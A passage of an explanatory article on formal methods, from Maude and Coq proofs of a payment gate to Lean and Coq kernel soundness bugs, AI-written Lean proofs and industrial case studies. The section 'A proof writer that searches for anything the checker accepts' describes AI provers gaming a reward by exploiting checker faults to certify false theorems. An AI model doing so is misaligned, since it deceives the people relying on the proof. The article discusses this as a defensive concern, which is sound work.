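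Such a term never reduces to an ordinary number, so the omission is fairly easy to find. Maude, a descendant of OBJ, has tools that check for sufficient completeness, termination and confluence.

Consistency fails if the equations make different data values equal. The mistake can look harmless. Someone might add an equation to express that the order of payments doesn't matter:

```
eq pay(A, pay(B, S)) = pay(B, pay(A, S)) .
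```

Near the limit, the order of requests matters. A request for 240 followed by one for 20 leaves a total of 240, but in the opposite order the gate pays 20 and refuses 240, leaving a total of 20. The equation therefore proves that 240 = 20. The line "protecting NAT" is meant to exclude both kinds of mistake. Riesco and colleagues explain that a protecting import neither adds values to the imported module nor merges existing ones.

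### States that nobody can tell apart

The no-confusion condition is right for numbers but too strict for states. None of the gate's equations makes two states equal, so in the initial algebra all states with different histories are different. For example, after a payment of 240, a refused request for 20 produces a new state, but the gate will behave exactly as before. A program that stores only the total merges these states, so it is not an initial algebra of the specification, even though no user could object to it.

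Goguen and others developed hidden algebra to solve this problem. *Hidden Algebra*, a page from the University of California, San Diego, separates sorts for data from sorts for states. Two data values are equal if the equations prove it, but two states count as equal if no experiment distinguishes them. For the gate, an experiment is any series of further requests followed by a reading of the total.

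There are infinitely many experiments, so the proof uses coinduction instead of trying them all. One proposes a relation between states, then shows that related states give the same reading and remain related after the same request. For the gate, the relation is "has the same total". Two states with the same total give the same reading. Given the same request, both accept or both refuse it, and their new totals are equal. No series of requests can distinguish them, so the gate has only 251 distinguishable states, one for each total from 0 to 250.

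This leaves the programmer free to choose a representation. An implementation based on the initial algebra stores every request, including refused ones, while the most compact one stores only the total. The list of successful payments that the accountants wanted is between these extremes. Meseguer and Goguen call the controversy over which extreme is best "rather pointless". They note that practical designs often fall in between, because saving storage can take more time.

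The result depends on which operations the signature includes. If the company added an operation that returned the most recent payment, many states with equal totals would become distinguishable.

### From Guttag, Zilles and Goguen to Maude

Meseguer and Goguen date the algebraic approach to 1975, when three versions appeared. Stephen Zilles, who had written about data abstraction with Barbara Liskov, was motivated by the modules of the programming language CLU. Guttag's thesis contributed the tests for completeness and consistency. Goguen, Thatcher, Wagner and Wright, who called themselves the ADJ group, proposed initial algebras.

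According to UCSD's *The OBJ Family*, the earliest versions of OBJ, from the mid-1970s, were the first to implement initial algebras by rewriting. Goguen also designed the language Clear with Rod Burstall. Nobody implemented it, but its ideas about modules that take other modules as parameters went into OBJ and influenced Ada, ML and C++.

| Language | Origin | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
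| OBJ3 | Goguen and colleagues | Runs equations, with modules that take other modules as parameters |
| CafeOBJ | Japan, under Kokichi Futatsugi | Adds hidden algebra and rules for transitions |
| Maude | José Meseguer and colleagues | Adds rules for transitions, search and model checking |
| CASL | CoFI, a largely European group | A common language for algebraic specification |
| Larch | Guttag, James Horning and others in the United States | Pairs a shared algebraic language with a separate interface language for each programming language |

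Equations about abstract values do not mention the pointers, exceptions and memory that programs in languages such as C and Modula-3 use. Larch addressed this with interface languages, which describe how a procedure in one of these languages behaves, using terms defined in Larch's shared algebraic part.

### What equations express well and badly

Equations suit data types such as numbers, lists, queues and sets, where the representation doesn't matter as long as each operation gives the right result. Goguen cites a theorem that every computable data type can be specified by a finite set of equations, though the writer may have to add auxiliary operations. The specification also serves as a prototype, since anyone can run it on examples.

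Operations that sometimes have no result are more awkward to specify. In Riesco and colleagues' specification of queues, the front element of an empty queue has to be a special error value. This requires a sort for errors and a larger sort that contains both errors and ordinary elements.

Systems with many stored values need many equations. If the gate's limit could vary, the writer would have to add limit(pay(A, S)) = limit(S) to state that a payment does not change it. Ten operations that change the state and ten that read it give a hundred combinations to cover. VDM's ext clause avoids the need for many of these equations. Omitting one does less harm in OBJ than in Z, because the term limit(pay(A, S)) would have no value, and a test for sufficient completeness would detect the omission.

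Equations are least suitable for systems in which several things can happen next. If one state can lead to two different outcomes, writing both as equations makes the outcomes equal. Maude therefore keeps equations for data and adds rewrite rules for transitions. Its logic has the same rules of deduction as equational logic except symmetry, so a step from one state to another does not imply a step back. These two rules describe a gate that checks requests and debits them later:

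```
crl [check] : request(A) total(N) => approved(A) total(N)
              if N + A <= 250 .
rl  [debit] : approved(A) total(N) => total(N + A) .
```

A state is now an unordered collection of items, which Maude's users call a soup (*Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, 2026). Suppose the gate starts with a total of 200 and requests for 40 and 30. Maude's search command can explore every order of events and look for a total above 250. One of the nine reachable states has a total of 270, because the gate approved both requests before debiting either. Maude's search requires no proof and returns a concrete example of the flaw, which Event-B revealed through a failed proof.

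If the search finds nothing, the result covers only what it explored. *Delayed Constraints in Narrowing for the Logic-Based Analyses of Real-Time Systems* (2026) describes the standard method as showing that a bad pattern is unreachable in a finite search space from one particular starting state. For the gate, a search that started from a total of 200 with two requests and found nothing would not cover three requests, while the induction proof covered any number of requests, taken one at a time. The paper adds that such analyses are in general neither sound nor complete for systems with dense time, where there is always another moment between any two.

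### How people use Maude and CafeOBJ now

Recent work with Maude mostly concerns systems made of several communicating parts. *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) models industrial controllers together with their physical surroundings. It uses symbolic states, each of which represents many concrete states by pairing a pattern with constraints on its variables. *A Formal Framework for Predicting Distributed System Performance under Faults (Extended Version)* (2026) applies statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations of a model to estimate a property to a chosen level of confidence. This scales to large systems but gives an estimate rather than a proof. *A Theory of Composable Lingos for Protocol Dialects* (2026) studies variants of communication protocols. It develops its proofs alongside Maude code for all its definitions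 and examples, which readers can run.

Researchers have used proof scores especially on security and payment protocols. Riesco and colleagues list cases including the Mondex electronic purse, version 1.2 of TLS (the protocol that secures web connections), and new versions of TLS and SSH designed to resist quantum computers. These proofs are about models of the protocols and do not show that any particular program implements a protocol correctly.

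Riesco and colleagues consider this gap especially important for industry, which needs assurance about the systems it deploys, and they acknowledge that proof scores have been used mostly in academia. They point to the K framework as a way forward. In K, which was originally developed in Maude, people define a whole programming language formally and derive analysis tools from the definition. A proof could then be about the program's own text, provided that the formal definition of the language is correct.

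## How does Coq check a proof, and can the checker be trusted?

French researchers began developing Coq in 1984. People write a program, its specification and its proof in a single language, and Coq checks the proof much as a compiler checks the types in a program. Coq rejects a proof with a missing case, whereas OBJ users could forget a case in a proof score without any warning.

### Propositions as types

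A type in an ordinary programming language describes a kind of value, such as whole numbers or text. Coq also treats statements as types, and the values of such a type are proofs of the statement. Logicians call this idea propositions as types, or the Curry-Howard correspondence.

Take the statement n ≤ m. Coq's library gives two ways to build a proof of it, where S m means m + 1:

```
le_n : forall n, n <= n
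le_S : forall n m, n <= m -> n <= S m
```

The rule le_n proves that a number is at most itself, and le_S turns a proof of n ≤ m into a proof of n ≤ m + 1. This expression is therefore a proof that 3 ≤ 5:

```
le_S 3 4 (le_S 3 3 (le_n 3))
```

The innermost part proves 3 ≤ 3, the part around it proves 3 ≤ 4, and the whole expression proves 3 ≤ 5. Coq checks the proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the claim, so it would reject the same expression as a proof of 3 ≤ 6. No expression proves 5 ≤ 3, because le_n starts with equal numbers and le_S only increases the right-hand number.

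More complex statements follow the same pattern:

| Statement | What counts as a proof |
|---|---|
| A and B | A pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | A proof of either one, with a label that records which |
| A implies B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| For every n, P(n) | A function that takes n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| False | Nothing, since this type has no values |

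A function that proves "for every n, P(n)" must return a proof of P(7) when given 7, so the type of its result depends on the value of its argument. Such types are called dependent types, and most programming languages don't have them.

Anyone who built a proof of False could turn it into a proof of every statement, including that the payment gate respects its limit and that it doesn't. This is because a function can treat each possible form of its argument as a separate case, and a value of type False has no possible forms. A function from False to any other statement therefore has no cases to fill in, and Coq accepts it.

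### The gate in Coq

The payment gate becomes a function that takes the limit, the total so far and the requested amount, and returns the new total. The type nat contains the whole numbers from zero up.

```
Require Import Arith List.

Definition pay (limit spent a : nat) : nat :=
  if spent + a <=? limit then spent + a else spent.

Theorem pay_within_limit : forall limit spent a : nat,
  spent <= limit -> pay limit spent a <= limit.
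Proof.
  intros limit spent a H.
  unfold pay.
  destruct (spent + a <=? limit) eqn:E.
  - apply Nat.leb_le in E. exact E.
  - exact H.
Qed.
```

The symbol <=? is a test that returns true or false when the program runs, while <= forms a statement that somebody can prove. The theorem states that pay preserves the gate's invariant.

The intros line picks an arbitrary limit, total and amount, and gives the name H to the assumption that spent ≤ limit. The goal, which is what Coq users call the statement still to be proved, is now pay limit spent a ≤ limit. The unfold line replaces pay with its definition. The destruct line splits the proof into two cases, one for each result of the test, and records the result under the name E.

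If the test returned true, the goal is spent + a ≤ limit. The library theorem Nat.leb_le shows that the test returns true exactly when the inequality holds, so it converts E into the goal. If the test returned false, the total is unchanged, so the goal is spent ≤ limit, which H already proves.

These lines build a function that takes the three numbers and H as arguments. The function makes the same test as the gate and returns either H or the converted E. As in Z, the proof would fail if a programmer removed the test.

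A series of requests needs a recursive function, which calls itself on the rest of the list:

```
Fixpoint run (limit spent : nat) (requests : list nat) : nat :=
  match requests with
  | nil => spent
  | a :: rest => run limit (pay limit spent a) rest
  end.
```

The proof that run never exceeds the limit is by induction, as in OBJ, and uses pay_within_limit for each request.

Coq accepts the function run only because each call works on a shorter list, so run must eventually stop. Without this rule, a user could define a function from nat to False that only calls itself. It would never return anything, but because of its type, applying it to any number would count as a proof of False. Proofs by induction are also recursive functions, so the termination check is part of what makes Coq's proofs trustworthy.

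### Tactics, the kernel and axioms

Commands such as intros and destruct are tactics, which are programs that build proofs. Some do much more, such as lia, which proves many statements about sums and inequalities automatically. At the command Qed, Coq passes the finished proof to its kernel, which checks all of it again from the basic rules.

A faulty tactic can therefore waste time but should not be able to establish a false theorem. If a tactic offered H in the case of a successful payment, the kernel would reject it, because H proves spent ≤ limit and the goal is spent + a ≤ limit. The same applies to proofs from an AI system. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had two AI provers complete proofs about cryptographic code. They wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel of Lean, another proof assistant,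 checks every proof.

Their argument assumes that the kernel is correct and that the code that builds the proof cannot interfere with it. The second assumption can fail because a tactic is an ordinary program. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project can corrupt the verification or destroy files on the user's computer. Someone who distrusts the writer of a proof should therefore export the finished proof as plain data and check it in a separate program.

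Users can also add axioms, statements that Coq accepts without proof. If someone declared as an axiom that spent + a ≤ limit for all numbers, the theorem about the gate would be easy to prove but meaningless. Coq's Admitted command similarly lets a user leave a proof unfinished and carry on as if the theorem held. Lean's equivalent is sorry. The commands Print Assumptions in Coq and #print axioms in Lean list everything unproved that a theorem depends on. *Did you prove it?*, a guide from the Lean community, raises the more basic question of whether Lean is checking a claimed proof at all.

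### From proof to running code

Coq can translate a function such as `pay` into OCaml or Haskell, ordinary programming languages with efficient compilers. This translation, called extraction, leaves out the proofs because they don't affect the numbers a function returns.

This omission can remove a safeguard. A programmer could write a version of pay that takes a proof that spent + a ≤ limit as an extra argument instead of checking the limit itself. Within Coq, nobody could call it without that proof. The extracted version has no such argument, so an agent that called it from OCaml could spend any amount. The version of pay above avoids this problem because it checks the limit itself.

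Extraction also handles numbers inefficiently. Coq defines a nat as zero or the successor of another nat, so by default the extracted program stores 10,000 cents as a chain of 10,000 links. Programmers often replace nat with the machine's integers for speed, but these can overflow, which is how the 8-bit machine let a payment of 120 through.

Anyone who runs extracted code has to trust the extraction program and the OCaml or Haskell compiler as well as the kernel. Some projects choose these tools carefully. One is SampCert, a Lean library that Amazon's cloud service uses to protect people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics. According to slides by Lean's developers, SampCert has its own extraction program, so its users need not trust Lean's compiler.

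### Lean and Isabelle

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its logic is close to Coq's, and Broekhoff (2025) lists the differences in a set of slides. One is that Lean's kernel automatically treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Another, cultural difference is that Lean's users freely assume that every statement is either true or false. Coq's users have to add this as an axiom, and many avoid it because without it, a proof that something exists also contains a method for computing it. Lean is also a programming language, and people write its tactics in Lean.

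Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge in the 1980s, checks each step as a proof is built, whereas Coq's kernel checks the finished proof. Isabelle's most widely used logic also has no dependent types. Its kernel provides a protected type called thm, for theorem, and a small set of functions that apply the rules of logic. Only these functions can create a value of type thm, so every tactic has to use them at each step. The seL4 team used Isabelle for its proofs.

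Most AI work on formal mathematics in 2025 and 2026 used Lean. The citation for a software award given to Lean in 2025 calls it the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics. One reason is its mathematical library, Mathlib, which gives AI systems material to train on and results to build on. Lean's developers count more than 270,000 formal theorems in it, by over 750 contributors. Lean's success then attracted more work. According to Lean's timeline, in July 2025 Harmonic's system Aristotle won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, and the Lean project received 10 million dollars in new funding. None of this means that Lean's logic suits AI better than Coq's. AI systems also write proofs in Coq, as OSS-Verify's agent does for open-source libraries.

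### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody had found a proof or a counterexample. Kumar's file, which he produced with the help of AI, contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. But the disproof was invalid because it exploited a fault in Lean's kernel.

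According to de Moura's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. Lean's release notes (2026) trace the fault to nested data types, whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. The kernel did not fully check an argument of that other type if the argument had no effect on the stored data. An invalid argument could therefore get through, and a hostile program could use it to prove any statement.

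The developers recommend that anyone who suspects a proof was written to deceive should use comparator, a tool that checks whether an exported proof establishes the intended statement. The July fault could also cause comparator to give a wrong result, because the defect was in the exported proof itself. Closer inspection of the kernel then revealed more faults. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed known soundness bugs, two of which, including the July bug, affected users of comparator.

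In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a different kind of fault. Lean appeared to accept a tiny proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The company stresses that the fault was not in the kernel. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text, a logical definition for proofs and compiled code for speed. When asked for text at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the entire text. Anyone who used both in one proof could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then prove anything.

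This fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in 4.34.0-rc1, a test release. It can be triggered only through native_decide, a tactic that proves a statement by running compiled code and trusting the result. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, which #print axioms displays. A careful reader would therefore have noticed a problem with the tiny proof, whereas the kernel fault from July left no such trace.

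### Comparable faults in Coq

Coq's developers maintain a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, and some of these bugs have not been fixed. By one estimate, people found about one critical bug a year on average.

A fault reported in 2026 affected Coq's termination check. According to VulnCheck, a security database, the check overlooked certain calls between functions defined together, so it accepted a definition that never terminates. A user could then construct a number n equal to its own successor and use n = n + 1 to prove False. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* dates the fault to Coq 8.20 and the repair to Rocq 9.2.0.

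Another fault concerned universes, the levels into which Coq sorts its types. Like the typing rules of Z, they prevent paradoxes about collections that contain themselves. Users can turn off universe checking for part of a file. According to VulnCheck, in versions up to 9.2.0 the kernel could leave the check off after that part ended, even though Coq reported that it was on again. This allowed a proof of False that used no axioms.

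Even the list of assumptions can be incomplete. VulnCheck describes a case in which someone can prove False in a part of a project where the universe check is off, then pass the result on so that Print Assumptions reports nothing unusual. Coq's developers list this as unfixed and rate the risk as moderate for people who don't use coqchk, a separate program that rejects the file.

### A proof writer that searches for anything the checker accepts

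A person who proves theorems in good faith seldom triggers faults like these, because doing so usually takes definitions that nobody would write for any other purpose. The faults may be a greater threat when the prover is an AI system, because developers often train such systems by rewarding every proof the checker accepts. A false proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a real one.

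A fault in the checker is most dangerous when the statement to be proved is false. If an AI system writes a payment gate that can let through payments over its limit, and then has to prove that the gate respects the limit, no valid proof exists. The checker could only accept a proof that exploits a fault, and the longer the system searches, the more likely it is to find such a proof. If it does, the company would install a flawed gate that had been certified as correct.

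Current models can find such faults. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another, which he had found with the help of the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it, according to the release notes for version 4.33.1. In both cases people disclosed the fault and the developers repaired it, and neither case involved a model deceiving a user who had asked for an honest proof. But they weaken the claim by Klaus and colleagues that AI output cannot compromise soundness, which now needs the condition that the kernel has no fault the AI can find.

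### Several kernels instead of one

One defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean's official kernel is in C++, while nanoda is in Rust and lean4lean is in Lean itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. If two kernels each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and these chances were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million.

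The kernel faults of July and August 2026 put this to the test:

| Fault in the official kernel | Fixed in | What nanoda did with the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fully check an argument inside a nested data type | 4.32.2 | Did not have this bug, but a proof could exploit a separate bug in nanoda at the same time |
| Could give different answers on whether two expressions are equal, depending on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Rejected both exploits |
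| Sometimes failed to recognise that an expression was a statement, and let a user read data out of its proof | 4.33.1 | Accepted it |

The fault that let users read data out of a proof is dangerous because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal. If one proof of a statement contained the number 0 and another contained 1, anyone who could read those numbers could prove that 0 = 1. Nanoda accepted the same false proof, which suggests that two separately written programs can share a mistake, perhaps because they follow the same design. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have this fault.

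The release notes for 4.32.2 describe a proof, written by Kumar, that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted because it exploited an unrelated fault in each. The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that errors happen by chance, so it doesn't apply to a proof designed to exploit faults in both programs. The developers advised anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to install the latest nanoda as well as the new version of Lean.

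Additional kernels still make deception harder, since an attacker needs a working exploit for every kernel in use. They help less if the attacker is an AI system that can examine all the kernels and try millions of files.

A stronger defence is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a statement that two newer programs, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Such a proof covers the checker's program, but not the computer that runs it. It also cannot use Lean's own axioms to show that those axioms are consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system that strong.

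### Proofs that nobody can read

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal AI model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The model took 11 days and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems in the process, with only occasional guidance from people.

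Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the de Bruijn factor, which is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. For the Lean version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 1995, the factor would be about 2,500, assuming 40 lines a page. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Wiles could cite earlier results that the Lean version had to prove.

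Nobody doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Lean proof follows a known argument, so experts could compare its outline with something they already understood. That argument comes from a 1995 exposition of Wiles's method, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was working on his own Lean proof.

No such comparison was possible for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. He published it as a Lean library with a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person who read one line every ten seconds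 for 2,000 hours a year would need 24 years to finish it. Alpöge acknowledged that the proof relies on mathematics he had not yet mastered.

A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mint reports that members of both communities had exported it as inert data, so that no code in the original files could interfere, and run several checkers on it, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, in which nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3. At first, lean4lean reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them when he raised the limit. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана*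 (2026), some additional checks were still running on 22 November, including a repeat check of the full export by the official kernel and an end-to-end check.

A long AI-written proof could hide an exploit, so the choice of checkers matters. To pass them all, a false proof would have to exploit faults in nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel at once, and also get past two programs that have themselves been proved correct. Acceptance by all of them is therefore very strong evidence that the proof is valid, considerably stronger than acceptance by the official kernel alone.

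The check would be of little use if the library proved the wrong statement. People could check the statement themselves because it is short and a person wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had defined the zeta function and stated the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement. Sutherland also examined whether statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis follow from it in Lean, which would be unlikely if the definitions were wrong.

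Mathematicians also want a proof to help them understand why a result is true. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that the computer is much pickier than he is, but that he did not yet understand why the hypothesis is true. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era".

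The company with the payment gate has less need to understand its proof, as long as the theorem is true and is the one it wanted. But mathematicians have had more than 160 years to agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, and few companies have a comparable statement of what their software should do.

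## What has been proved about real software, and did it help?

Some organisations have written a formal specification for software they delivered, and a few have proved that their code meets it. It is hard to tell whether this improved the software, because hardly anyone pays to build the same system both with and without formal methods. Studies of Z and VDM therefore mostly compare defect counts for pieces of code that also differed in other ways. Random testing and hired attackers have provided further evidence about systems verified in Coq and Isabelle.

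### CICS and CDIS: much specification, little proof

CICS, the transaction software that IBM specified with help from Oxford, had about 500,000 lines of code in the early 1990s and ran at 30,000 sites. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that after years of patches, the CICS developers could no longer keep track of what the code did. They specified basic services, such as the storage manager, in Z and rewrote them. The release that IBM shipped in 1989 had 268,000 new or changed lines, of which 37,000 had a complete Z specification and about 11,000 a partial one. Nobody proved that the code met these specifications, because the developers thought the proofs would take too long.

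IBM estimated that Z had reduced the development cost of the release by 9%, compared with an estimate of what the same code would have cost without Z. It supplied no data from earlier releases to check the figure against. Its staff also told the surveyors that customers reported 60% fewer faults in the code specified in Z than in the rest, but the Z code consisted of rewritten basic services and the rest was other kinds of code. The staff attributed the difference to the detailed reviews that a formal specification required, which revealed design errors early.

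An earlier IBM paper, Nix and Collins's *Use of software engineering, including the Z notation* (1988), had claimed only that defects could be reduced "for ultimately little additional development cost". Teaching notes from the University of Washington put the eventual saving at almost $5.5 million. Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, concludes that people will keep quoting the 9% figure although there is little hard evidence for it. Craigen and colleagues add that Z had hardly spread within IBM beyond the CICS group.

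More data exist for CDIS, a system of about 200,000 lines of code that Praxis delivered in 1992 to display information to air traffic controllers in London. According to *Redevelopment of an Industrial Case Study Using Event B and Rodin*, the formal development produced about 1,200 pages of specification, in a variant of VDM, and 3,000 pages of design, but nobody applied formal reasoning to the specification. The developers did attempt some proofs about the network software. Finney reports that these attempts exposed a fault in the timing of concurrent processes that testing would have missed.

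Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, analysed the project's fault records, about 3,000 reports from before delivery and others from the two years after it. They grouped the code by the method Praxis had used to design it. In the table below, CCS is a notation for processes that communicate. The figures are Finney's, with two rows that she had transposed now corrected.

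| Design method | Lines of code | Changes per 1,000 lines before delivery | Changes per 1,000 lines after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite state machines | 19,064 | 13.6 | 0.31 |
| VDM | 61,061 | 25.2 | 0.72 |
| VDM with CCS | 22,201 | 9.1 | 0.41 |
| All formal methods | 102,326 | 19.6 | 0.58 |
| Informal | 78,278 | 21.0 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the formally designed code needed about as many corrections as the rest. After delivery, the informally designed code needed almost three times as many as the formally designed code. But Praxis had used formal design mainly for the critical modules and given those to its best developers, while it designed the user interface informally. Either fact could explain some or all of the difference.

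The table may also understate the benefit of formal specification. Pfleeger and Hatton found that the modules were unusually simple and independent of each other, whether Praxis had designed them formally or informally, and thought the formal specification was probably the reason. If so, the informally designed code benefited too, and a comparison between the two groups would not show that benefit.

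Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence. Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* compares one Praxis system, which had 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines, with an average of 1.05 for organisations with the highest rating for their development process. Praxis also tested thoroughly and had unusually skilled staff, so we can't credit the gap to its notation alone.

### A gateway built twice

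At least one company ran a parallel experiment. British Aerospace Systems and Equipment had two separate teams develop a trusted gateway, a device that reads messages and sends each to a high-security or low-security output according to its classification. Both teams followed the company's usual process and did no proofs, but one added a specification in VDM.

Finney reports that the engineer who analysed the requirements with VDM asked about 60 questions, and the other engineer about 40. Roughly 19 of the VDM engineer's questions concerned data, compared with 4 of the other engineer's. The VDM engineer's questions revealed an exceptional case missing from the requirements. The conventional team overlooked it and found the error only when its finished program failed tests that the VDM team had written. Fixing the program at that stage raised a standard measure of its complexity from 10 to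 74. The VDM team used 81% of its budget and the conventional team 87%, though these figures exclude the cost of training.

This is better evidence of cause than the CDIS figures, but it comes from one small program. Each side had one engineer doing the analysis, so the better questions may have been due to the engineer's skill rather than the method. The two designers also differed in experience, and the one on the VDM side wrote his design in ordinary pseudocode before translating it into VDM.

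### Tokeneer and Mondex: proof as part of development

Tokeneer is a system that controls entry to a secure room with a smart card and a fingerprint. The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned Praxis to redevelop one component as a demonstration. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes two documents written in Z, a specification of about 100 pages and a more detailed design. The code is in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada in which programmers can annotate code with conditions for a tool to prove.

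The team proved that the specification had the required security properties, that the design refined the specification, and that the code had certain security and functional properties. The core had 9,939 lines of code and 16,564 lines of annotations and comments. Three people worked on the project part-time over a year, for a total of 260 person-days. They spent 75 of those days coding and proving the core, and only 10 on system testing.

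A separate company, SPRE, simulated a year of use in about two weeks. It recorded two failures within the scope of the project, both omissions from the user manual, so Barnes and colleagues reported no defects in the core. AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, later put the number of defects found since delivery at four, still very few for almost 10,000 lines. However, *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) examined a small part of the Tokeneer code and "was not impressed".

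There was no second version of Tokeneer for comparison, and people from Praxis, the NSA and the testing company wrote the paper. They leave open whether the method works for very large systems, or for anyone other than the specialists at Praxis. The proofs have at least been maintainable. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) reports that the company moved the code to a newer version of SPARK and verified it again.

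Mondex was a smart card that stored money and could pay another card directly, without contacting a bank, so a flaw could have let people create money. Susan Stepney, David Cooper and Jim Woodcock described the system in Z at two levels and published a version of the specification and proof in 2000. In the abstract model, a transfer is a single step that either moves the money or loses it and records the loss. In the concrete model, the cards exchange a series of messages, any of which may fail to arrive. The refinement proof showed that these exchanges could never create money and that the cards' logs accounted for any money lost.

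The abstract model took about 20 pages, the concrete model about 60 and the proof about 200, all done by hand. The work exposed a flaw in a secondary protocol, which the developers then changed. In 1999 the card received the highest rating under the European security standard of the time. In 2006, a group at the University of Augsburg checked most of the proof by machine and found small errors in it and in the theory behind it, but none that undermined the design. The group also pointed out that the proof assumed secure cryptography. The public record contains no defect counts for comparing the card with an ordinary payment card.

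### CompCert and random testing

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and proved correct in Coq. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so an error in the compiler can break a program whose source code is correct. They proved that if the source program has a defined meaning and CompCert produces an output, the output behaves in a way that the source program permits. CompCert may still refuse to compile a program, and the theorem does not cover programs without a defined meaning, such as those that read past the end of an array.

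The translation takes more than a dozen passes, each with its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. In 2009, Leroy reported that the work totalled 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%. In his tests, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used free compiler, at a normal level of optimisation.

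Xuejun Yang and his colleagues at the University of Utah then tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs that each had exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was faulty. By 2011, after three years, they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code from a valid program without warning.

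The errors found in CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover. CompCert had none of the optimisation faults that appeared in all the other compilers tested. By early 2011, the developers had repaired the unproved parts, and tests using about six years of processor time had found no further cases of wrong code.

This supports a causal claim far better than the defect counts do. Every compiler faced the same kind of test, and the testers had no stake in the result. CompCert was smaller than its competitors and optimised less, so it had fewer places for errors. But that alone would not explain why the errors the testers found were in parts the proof did not cover.

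### seL4 from specification to binary

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small program that has full control of the machine and keeps all other programs apart. The team proved in Isabelle that its C code is functionally correct, by means of two refinements. An abstract specification describes what each call to the kernel does and leaves some choices open, such as which program runs next. An executable specification, which a tool produced from a prototype in the language Haskell, settles those choices and fixes the data structures. One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and another that the C code refines the executable one.

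The team's 2009 paper reports 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof. The proof work took twenty person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

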